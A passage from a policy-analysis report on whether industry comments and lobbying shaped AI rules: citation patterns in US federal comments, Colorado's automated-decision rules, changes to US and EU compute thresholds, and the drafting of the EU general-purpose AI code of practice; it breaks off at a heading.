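For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They set aside 10,452 as probably too short to contain anything substantive, and individuals had written 80% of those. After further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained, of which businesses had written 709, more than any other group. An official with a deadline and thousands of comments to read has good reason to sort them in a similar way, which can leave companies as the largest group even when individuals sent a large majority of the comments.

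Tran and colleagues examined whether companies dominate the evidence that reaches regulators. They extracted the sources cited in each comment and compared comments of equal length.

| Type of commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 |
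| Business | 1.0 |
| Individual | 0.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to information capture, in which an industry gains control by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can match. They also note that the companies' sparse citations are hard to reconcile with their own calls for evidence-based policy.

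This should ease the worry that developers overwhelm officials with studies, but citations are only one kind of evidence. A developer can describe its unpublished test results without citing anything, and those results may be exactly what the regulator lacks. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual companies did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations that represent them. The study covered only the evidence commenters supplied and did not measure whether officials used it.

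Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups in how much they cited their own work, although they had expected businesses to do so most. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses. When companies cited research by their own staff, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this difference as a lead for further work because it rests on only 117 citations by companies.

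Individuals are in the weakest position. They cite few sources, many answer only one of the 52 questions, and they rarely coordinate on a specific request that an official could accept or refuse. They also have fewer other ways of being heard than a company, which can still send a lobbyist or testify to Congress if its comment has no effect.

### Colorado's 2026 rules, before and after

Colorado's rules on automated decisions allow a closer comparison, because the state published a draft, took comments and then revised the draft. The rules cover systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Most duties fall on "deployers", the organisations that use these systems. Although the rules contain no risk threshold, they need a similar cut-off for how much an automated score must affect a decision before the duties apply.

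Colorado's legislature made some of the biggest concessions before there was any draft to comment on. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act*, the new law omits mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care.

Colorado's attorney general took informal comments until 13 July and published proposed rules on 11 August. On the official web page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the attorney general asked people to write by 4 September if they wanted to affect a revised draft. That draft was published on 6 October, before a public hearing on 26 October.

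The US Chamber of Commerce sent comments in September and responded to the revised draft in detail on the day of the hearing. In its letter, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber credited the attorney general's office with "a number of constructive revisions" and listed the changes it still wanted. The table compares the Chamber's account with the text of the August proposal, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The third column gives only the Chamber's side, and the Chamber has a reason to dwell on refusals.

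| Issue | August draft | October draft, according to the Chamber | Did business get its way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties apply | Public asked to choose between two tests | Adopts a test the Chamber supports, but presumes that a score mattered if it matched the outcome | Partly |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged, with a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" | No, apart from the promise |
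| Correcting errors | People can correct inaccurate personal data, with no stated exception for scores | Opinions, predictions and scores exempt | Yes |
| Seeing scores | Deployers must disclose them on request | Unchanged | No |
| Sources of personal data | Deployers must name each one | Unchanged, and presumes that deployers know where their suppliers got the data | No |
| Data that someone else holds | No duty to list the holders | Deployers must list them within 15 days | No |
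| Human review of decisions | Detailed standards for reviewers | Still more prescriptive than the law requires | Mostly no |

The cut-off for the duties mattered most, because a company outside it can ignore much of the rest of the rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says the choice between the two tests would decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are regulated at all. In July, CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, had asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose tools fall outside the rules if a person keeps full authority over the decision.

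By contrast, if software gives a job applicant a low score and a recruiter sees the score and rejects the applicant, the October draft presumes that the score influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this, for instance by showing that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter might have reached the same decision without the software.

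Two of the other changes are less clear than the table suggests. The exemption for scores may only restate existing law, in which case business gained little beyond clarity. The duty to list who holds the data may not add a burden, because the August draft had required deployers to hand over all the personal data used in a decision, and a list may be easier to provide when another company has the data.

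Consumer groups were not satisfied either. In a joint comment, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the proposed rules on automated decisions a positive step, but EPIC's lawyer told the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". On the same day, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, technology, banking and other business groups complained about the short time to prepare and about conflicts with existing laws. Every group has a reason to keep asking for changes until the rules are final, so complaints from both sides do not show that the draft was balanced.

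The attorney general largely refused business requests on the points where the Chamber's letter allows a comparison, and the provisions that survived, such as the right to see one's score, mostly protect consumers. Those provisions were already in the August draft, so consumer groups did not win them by commenting. Their comments may have stopped the attorney general from giving way to business, or may have made no difference.

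## Did comments move the compute thresholds that governments set?

A compute threshold is a number, so anyone can see whether it changed after a consultation. The US government consulted on one in 2024, but the rule never took effect. The European Commission consulted on another in 2025 and then raised it tenfold, giving a reason that was only partly technical. The two best-known thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, were already in place by then, and neither had gone through a public consultation first.

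### The origins of 10^25 and 10^26

President Biden set the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025). The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until the department defined its own technical conditions. Executive orders do not go through notice and comment, so the public had no formal chance to object to the figure.

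The European Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, so there was no threshold to comment on. Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission added the 10^25 threshold in closed talks at the end of 2023. According to DOT Europe's *AI Act*, six technology trade associations complained that other late additions, on copyright, had no impact assessment or stakeholder consultation. The compute threshold had neither as well.

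Outsiders may still have influenced both governments. Scholars and AI developers had publicly supported compute thresholds, but that doesn't show who chose either number.

The Act explains its compute threshold only in general terms. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, describes training compute as one approximation of a model's capabilities and calls the figure an "initial threshold", but does not explain why the exponent is 25. Under *Article 51*, a model above the figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate models below it.

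The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 greatly affects which companies are covered. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) put the cost of a training run at about $100 million for the US threshold of 10^26 and about $10 million for the EU threshold of 10^25. He thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one run, but that many companies, including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected.

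Critics called the figures arbitrary. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. The same article reports that the people who wrote the rules considered them an imperfect starting point. An arbitrary line can still be useful, since a rule for the largest models needs a cutoff. But when a figure is published without a calculation, commenters have nothing to check, which makes it hard to challenge with evidence.

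### The American proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty. Its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), accepted comments until 11 October. The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold and would have made developers report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The Bureau specifically asked about the technical parameters that would trigger reporting, so commenters could challenge the threshold.

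The Bureau changed another figure before the public saw the proposal. The executive order also covered large computing clusters whose machines were connected at over 100 gigabits per second, and the Bureau raised this threshold to 300, which left out clusters with slower connections. Comments on the proposal cannot have caused this change, although earlier conversations with companies might have.

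At least six organisations put their comments online, three of them business associations and three think tanks or advocacy groups. This sample is too small to show who dominated the consultation. That would require a count of the Bureau's full comment file.

The three business associations, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and the software industry's SIIA, mainly made requests about the reporting schedule. The Chamber (2024) wanted annual reports, and CCIA (2024) wanted one or two a year. Of the six comments, the clearest objection to the threshold came from a think tank, the Center for Data Innovation. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to using compute to decide who must report.

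The other two groups wanted the government to receive more information. The Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* asked for broader quarterly reports and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary channel for staff and third parties.

The reporting schedule may have mattered more to the largest developers than the threshold did, because their next models were likely to exceed any plausible threshold. The schedule also affected how much the government would learn. A company that reported once a year and described only the next six months could plan and start a training run in the other half of the year, before its next report was due.

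The Bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, so there is no final figure to compare with the proposed one. California's legislature used the same figure, 10^26, in an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and the state's 2025 law on frontier models also uses it.

### From 10^22 to 10^23 in Europe

The European consultation was about a lower threshold, which helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. The threshold therefore matters to developers and also to writers and publishers who want to know what a model was trained on. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk start only at the higher threshold of 10^25.

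The AI Act suggests that a model is general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its developer trained it on "a large amount of data". The Act doesn't define a large amount. For a typical language model, the Commission estimates training compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion. In effect, the consultation was about which of these counted as a large amount of data.

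The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) proposed a compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP and was open for replies from 22 April to 22 May. On 18 July, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

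| | Consultation paper | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
| What the model can produce | Text or images | Text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt |
| Effect of meeting the test | Presumed general-purpose unless evidence shows otherwise | Indicates that the model is general-purpose, with exceptions |
| Models used to justify the figure | 4, from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 8, from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP |
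| Accuracy required of compute estimates | Approximations valid if they change the result by less than 5% | Within 30% |
| When a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties | Above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Above a third of the original model's training compute |

Most of these changes reduced the burden on companies. The law firm Freshfields concluded that fewer models would now be presumed to qualify as general-purpose. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might have been. But the Commission extended the test to models that produce speech or video, which the consultation paper had not presumed to be general-purpose.

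For many businesses, the last row of the table matters more than the headline figure. Suppose a bank adapts a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the consultation paper, the bank would have taken on a provider's duties after using about 3 × 10^21 FLOP on the adaptation. The final guidelines raised that threshold to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times more.

### The Commission's reason for the change

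The Commission explained the new figure in a footnote. Some of the models it had used to justify 10^22 were research models from non-commercial groups, such as universities, and it now considered them unrepresentative of the models the law should cover.

The arithmetic supports this account. The consultation paper listed four models with roughly a billion parameters or more. The Commission dropped the two research models, which had used the least compute, 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The other two had used 7.5 × 10^22 and 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which average about 10^23. Dropping the research models was therefore enough to produce the new figure, even without the six models the Commission added.

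Only some of the added evidence was new. The guidelines don't name the models, but two of the descriptions match small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, released a few days after the consultation opened. Two others match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, both available since September 2024. The AI Office could have used those two in its first paper, so something other than new models probably prompted it to look again.

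It is also debatable whether dropping the research models was a technical correction. The AI Act is about models that companies place on the market, so looking at commercial developers makes sense. But the threshold is meant to indicate whether a model can perform a wide range of tasks, and that doesn't depend on whether a university or a company trained it. Deciding that research models are unrepresentative is partly a judgement about whom the law should burden.

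### Who asked for a higher figure?

The guidelines do not identify who, if anyone, asked for 10^23. Several organisations published their views, but none of these is an obvious source of the change.

AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, answered "Yes" in its *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the General-purpose AI Rules* (2025) when asked whether 10^22 was a reasonable threshold. It objected to using compute as the only test, and asked that banks not become "providers" by fine-tuning someone else's model. The final guidelines largely met the request about fine-tuning, but changed the 10^22 threshold that AFME had accepted.

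The German research institute FIZ Karlsruhe answered "No" to the same question in its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025), but did not ask for a higher threshold. It worried that developers would design capable models to stay below the threshold, for example through distillation, in which a large model helps to train a smaller one. It preferred benchmarks or a risk assessment. As a fallback, it suggested two thresholds, with case-by-case decisions for models between them.

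The final guidelines did little to address that worry. Developers do not have to count the compute used to train the larger model, but they must count the compute they use to generate private training data with it.

A tally of the answers to this question would correctly show the bankers supporting the lower figure and the institute opposing it. But it would be misleading, because the institute feared that powerful models would escape regulation, which a higher threshold makes easier.

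The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, also objected to the test, warning that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers (BSA, 2025). The Commission kept the threshold but changed it from a legal presumption to an indication with exceptions.

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepted compute as a measure for the time being. It asked the Commission to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, ideally before the new duties began in August 2025, but made no request about 10^22. The Commission did not raise the systemic-risk threshold in the guidelines, which cannot amend the Act.

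The same paper asked for flexibility in estimating compute, and the final guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. A developer could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP and be within that margin even if it had used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the systemic-risk threshold. The paper also asked the Commission not to count compute used to generate synthetic data. The Commission exempted this compute only when the data is publicly accessible, and required developers to count the compute for private samples even if they later discard them.

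These requests and outcomes show preference attainment, not influence, and a handful of published replies may not resemble the rest.

### Lobbying or better evidence?

The public consultation was one of several possible causes. The Commission also took advice from a pool of experts set up by its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, and presented an earlier version of the guidelines to member states on 30 June 2025. A government that wanted to protect its local developers could have pressed for a higher compute threshold then, without replying to the consultation.

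A single letter can also contain both lobbying and evidence. Suppose a company that wants a higher threshold so it can avoid the rules writes to the AI Office and correctly points out that two of the Office's four examples are university projects. Officials who agree with the argument may be responding to the facts. If they would have made the same change after hearing it from a university, the company's power probably had little to do with their decision.

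Several kinds of record would help to separate these explanations:

| Record | Would point towards evidence | Would point towards lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| All replies to the consultation | Respondents supplied data on commercial models | Many companies asked for a higher figure without supplying data |
| Dated advice from the Joint Research Centre and its experts | They recommended 10^23 on technical grounds before anyone asked for it | They supplied the calculation after officials had chosen the figure |
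| The version shown to member states, with minutes | It already contained 10^23 and an explanation | It still contained 10^22, and governments objected to the burden |
| Notes of meetings with companies, and internal drafts | Officials discussed which models were typical | Officials discussed which companies would escape the rules |

The order of events across all the records would matter most, because no single record would be conclusive. For example, if the June version already contained 10^23, objections at that meeting cannot have caused the change, but a company might have secured it in May.

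The published evidence better supports the explanation that the Commission raised the figure as a technical correction. The Commission gave a specific reason, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But if officials had raised the figure mainly to spare smaller companies, they would also have had a motive to give a technical reason.

### Pressure to raise 10^25

The systemic-risk threshold has drawn more political pressure. EU policymakers began considering an update after the Chinese developer DeepSeek became prominent in January 2025, according to Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. That July, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a way for developers to rebut it.

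If the Commission raises the compute threshold, the people who asked for the change will have had quite different reasons. A government may want to protect a domestic company, while a safety researcher may want regulators to concentrate on the most dangerous models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 could satisfy both.

A threshold that is left unchanged covers more models each year as developers use more compute, including some that are well behind the most advanced. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months, which is consistent with Clark's prediction two years earlier. The Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

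On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Being above the threshold now has more serious consequences, which gives developers close to 10^25 a stronger reason to lobby for a higher figure.

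The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but the Parliament or the member states can block. It normally opens drafts of such acts to public feedback for four weeks, so a revision would probably give the public its first formal chance to comment on a specific replacement for 10^25.

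## Who shaped the EU code's rules on acceptable risk?

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it doesn't set an acceptable level. The EU left the details to a code of practice, which 13 independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. The final text lets each developer define acceptable risk for itself. Developers had better access to the drafters than anyone else. The final text adopted their position on whether every developer must treat discrimination as a systemic risk, but the rules on outside evaluation became stricter despite their objections.

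### What signing the code means

Signing the code is voluntary. A developer that signs can use the code to show that it meets duties that began to apply on 2 August 2025, but signing does not guarantee that it is complying with the law. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it meets these duties some other way and may face closer scrutiny, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

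The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), contains the rules on acceptable risk and consists of ten commitments. It applies only to models with systemic risk, mostly those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

The Commission's AI Office chose the 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It selected them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests", according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Nine led the work on the safety chapter. Some were also prominent in the OECD's consultation. Yoshua Bengio had answered it, and Markus Anderljung had co-written the paper on risk thresholds that its respondents recommended most often.

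### Who could reach the drafters

Everyone who joined the process could comment in writing on each of the three drafts.

| Stage | Published | Comments due | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial consultation | – | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | – |
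| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – |

The first draft had the shortest deadline, at two weeks. In the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the AI Office asked for an opinion on every section and measure, and promised a final code that would reflect the submissions "as far as possible". The drafters then had three weeks to deal with 354 responses before the second draft came out. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) warned that some passages might be unchanged only because the drafters had not got to them yet. They had therefore not necessarily rejected a request that was missing from that draft.

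Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office expected each working group to meet three times. It held a separate workshop for developers on 23 October, three weeks before anyone else had a draft to comment on.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, is the fullest account of what followed. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They interviewed participants and obtained confidential lobbying papers.

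| Channel | Developers | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Written comments | Yes | Yes |
| Plenaries and working groups | Yes | Yes |
| Workshops with the chairs | Several, from October 2024 | One for civil society, after the third draft |
| Minutes of the developers' workshops | Attended in person | Not distributed, despite a commitment to do so |

In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not comment or unmute themselves during the discussion, but they could react with emojis. Some had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document to be discussed. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wanted to find allies but had no full list of participants, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards.

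At a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations to participate, and the reported list for the developers' workshops had a little over 30 companies, 15 of them American. But those companies could speak directly with the people writing the code, while the other participants mostly competed to get a question into the top ten.

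Meeting developers separately made sense because they had to be able to follow the code and knew things about their models that nobody else did. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The separate meetings would have been easier to defend if the AI Office had shared the minutes, because other participants could then have answered the companies' arguments.

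Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process for its inclusiveness but also said that the speed of drafting and the technical knowledge required were barriers. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly warned readers of his *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that most of the post would be "pretty inside-baseball-y".

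The last stage was the least open. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, and the final text appeared more than three months later. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version during this period. They do not name the companies or say how they know. Paul Nemitz is a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which also took part in the OECD's consultation.

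### Three provisions across four texts

The table tracks three of the choices in any threshold: how much risk to allow, which harms count and who measures them. The table's source for the first draft's list of risks is the law firm Latham & Watkins, and its source for the rest of that column is the drafters' later explanations of their changes.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
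|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines acceptable risk | Developers write a safety framework, but its scope is unclear | Developers, following any AI Office guidance | Developers compare each model with their own criteria | Developers, who must justify their criteria and leave a safety margin |
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six, including large-scale discrimination | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Discrimination becomes a risk for "potential consideration" | Four, without discrimination |
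| Outside evaluation before release | Included, with little detail on who is qualified | Only if the developer cannot rule out added risk or lacks expertise | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required unless the model is similar to a safe one or no evaluator is available |

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under the second draft, developers had to divide each risk into tiers and identify at least one tier they considered unacceptable. They could base the tiers on a model's capabilities, on harmful scenarios or on expected harm.

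Two conditions limited developers' freedom. The tiers had to be on a scale comparable between companies where possible, and developers had to follow any available AI Office guidance, "including but not limited to the choice of unacceptable level of risk". The AI Office could therefore have set a common limit that the companies that signed would have had to use.

Neither condition appears in the final measure on acceptance criteria. Each signatory now defines its own tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory must also explain why its criteria keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

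Suppose one developer sets its top tier for cyberattacks at a model that lets an amateur break into a small company's network, and another sets it at a model that could help shut down a national power grid. Both tiers describe capabilities, and both developers could justify their choice. The second developer tolerates far more risk, but the code gives the AI Office no common scale for comparing them.

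The think tank CSET thinks that requiring developers to set criteria in advance offers some protection, because it stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. That protection is limited, because a developer can confirm its framework as late as two weeks before it puts a model on the market and can update it later. But the developer must give the AI Office an unredacted copy and explain each change, so officials would at least notice a relaxed limit.

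The final text is stricter in one way. Under the third draft's general commitment, the comparison with a developer's criteria only had to "inform" the developer's decision to proceed. Signatories to the final code may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, reassess the model and, where necessary, restrict, withhold or withdraw it.

It is unclear who asked for the two conditions to be removed. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, criticised the second draft as "overly prescriptive" and objected to its performance indicators. One of these measured the percentage of risks for which a developer had defined an unacceptable tier. The drafters removed every indicator from the third draft, as the paper's sponsor wanted. But the paper does not mention AI Office guidance on acceptable risk or a common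 scale.

The drafters may have decided on their own that officials were not ready to set a limit, or developers may have objected in a workshop. The minutes might show which happened. The change is also evidence against the idea that the expert circle simply wrote its own views into the code, because Anderljung's earlier paper had recommended deciding how much risk is too much and then deriving capability thresholds from that. The final code makes the capability tiers compulsory and the risk estimates behind them optional.

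Developers also have some collective influence over which tiers count as "appropriate", as the code requires. A developer can meet this requirement through best practice, which the code defines as the methods that developers of such models accept as best. Several of them had already published frameworks built on capability tiers.

The public has a much smaller role. Developers can use surveys and community consultations, among other optional methods, to learn how their models affect people. The measure on acceptance criteria does not require them to ask anyone outside the company how much risk they would accept. Developers only have to describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence their decision to proceed.

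### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the drafters merged automated research into loss of human oversight. They kept discrimination, but only if it was illegal and did not result from intentional misuse. They also added a weaker category of risks for developers to consider, including privacy violations and the spread of child sexual abuse material.

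According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft used identical wording in their confidential papers to ask for illegal discrimination to be moved to the weaker category. The drafters made this change in the third draft.

Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern", and civil society organisations protested in an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the change conflicts with the AI Act, which includes negative effects on fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk and gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples.

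Of the three provisions, this one shows the closest match between a company's request and a change. The request was for a specific change to the second draft, and the drafters made it in the third. But the two companies had sent their papers to EU governments, not to the drafters. Governments may have passed on the argument when they met the chairs, or the companies may have made it again in a workshop. The identical wording suggests coordination, as the investigators say, though both companies could have copied it from a trade association.

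The argument also had some merit. The AI Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, but even much simpler software can discriminate against job applicants. Whether a model causes discrimination often depends on how an employer or bank uses it. The lobby-register paper made a related point when it asked for a list limited to risks that developers can effectively reduce in the model itself.

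However, the drafters already knew this when they wrote the second draft. They had listed their criteria for choosing risks, including whether a risk was specific to highly capable models and whether a developer could assess it, and still included discrimination. Lobbying is a plausible reason they changed their minds between December and March, but so is a legal objection that would have persuaded them no matter who raised it.

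The final list has four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, the environment and child sexual abuse material. They then decide which of these are systemic, so a developer has to consider discrimination but can conclude that it needs no further assessment.

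Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 criticised the third draft for leaving a similar judgement to developers. The final wording gives critics slightly stronger grounds for complaint, because a company that never considered discrimination would be breaking the code. Three of the four compulsory risks also resemble the narrow set of dangers that participants at the OECD's Paris session noticed in developers' own frameworks.

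### Why outside evaluation became stricter

The drafters recorded each side's feedback on outside evaluation after the first draft. Developers worried that there were few qualified evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become a form of government pre-approval. Others wanted mandatory testing before release. Some respondents thought the first draft was too weak, while others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary.

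The second draft was a compromise. A developer needed outside assessors only if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself, or if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. The drafters also clarified that developers could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

The lobby-register paper still objected to "mandatory third-party risk assessments", which it said could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. But the drafters made outside assessment the default in the third draft, and kept that default in the final text with two exceptions.

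A developer may skip outside evaluation for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score higher on relevant tests, except for minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know the reference model in detail. Under the code, a developer counts as knowing its own models this well, along with any others for which it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. The second draft would have let a developer compare its model with any systemic-risk model on the EU market.

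The second exception applies if a developer searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception partly answers the complaint about a shortage of evaluators, but it could also help a company that offers terms no good evaluator would accept.

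The choice of reference model creates another weakness. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference if there are no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable, even if no outsider has evaluated it. A newer model that completes the code's assessment process can then become a reference too. A company could in principle move well beyond the original model through a series of minor increases without an outside evaluation, although it would have to argue each time that the risk had not materially risen.

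Even so, supporters of mandatory testing got more of what they asked for than the companies did. They may not have caused the change, because several drafters work on AI safety and could have favoured outside testing from the start. Developers may also have cared more about other provisions. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft weakened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts".

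### The investigation and the Ombudsman complaint

Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the largest technology companies successfully lobbied for a much weaker code. Its evidence on access is strong because participants, several of them named, described the same restrictions in detail, and the drafters listed the developers' workshops among the key features of the process. In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council, which had complained to Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure", backed the investigation.

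The evidence on influence is weaker. Matching a leaked request to a later draft shows that a company got what it wanted, but not that its request caused the change. The investigators concentrated on provisions where the companies had succeeded. They say little about outside evaluation, which became stricter in the same draft that downgraded discrimination as a risk. They also finished before the final text existed. Some of their sources were anonymous civil society participants with an interest in how the code turned out, and the Commission had not answered the investigators' questions when they published.

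The investigation also examined Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), the consultants the Commission had hired to support the process. Wavestone had won a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

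These ties matter because, according to insiders, the consultants not only handled logistics but also collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises 354 responses can affect which arguments the drafters notice, even without meaning to. Nobody has published an example of a distorted summary.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management who has studied EU conflict-of-interest rules, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. Demmke thought they might still be a political problem, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. Wavestone did not answer questions about conflicts, citing its clients' privacy, and the other two did not reply.

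In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025). It is unclear whether the Ombudsman has ruled, so the conflict of interest remains an allegation.

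### The threat not to sign

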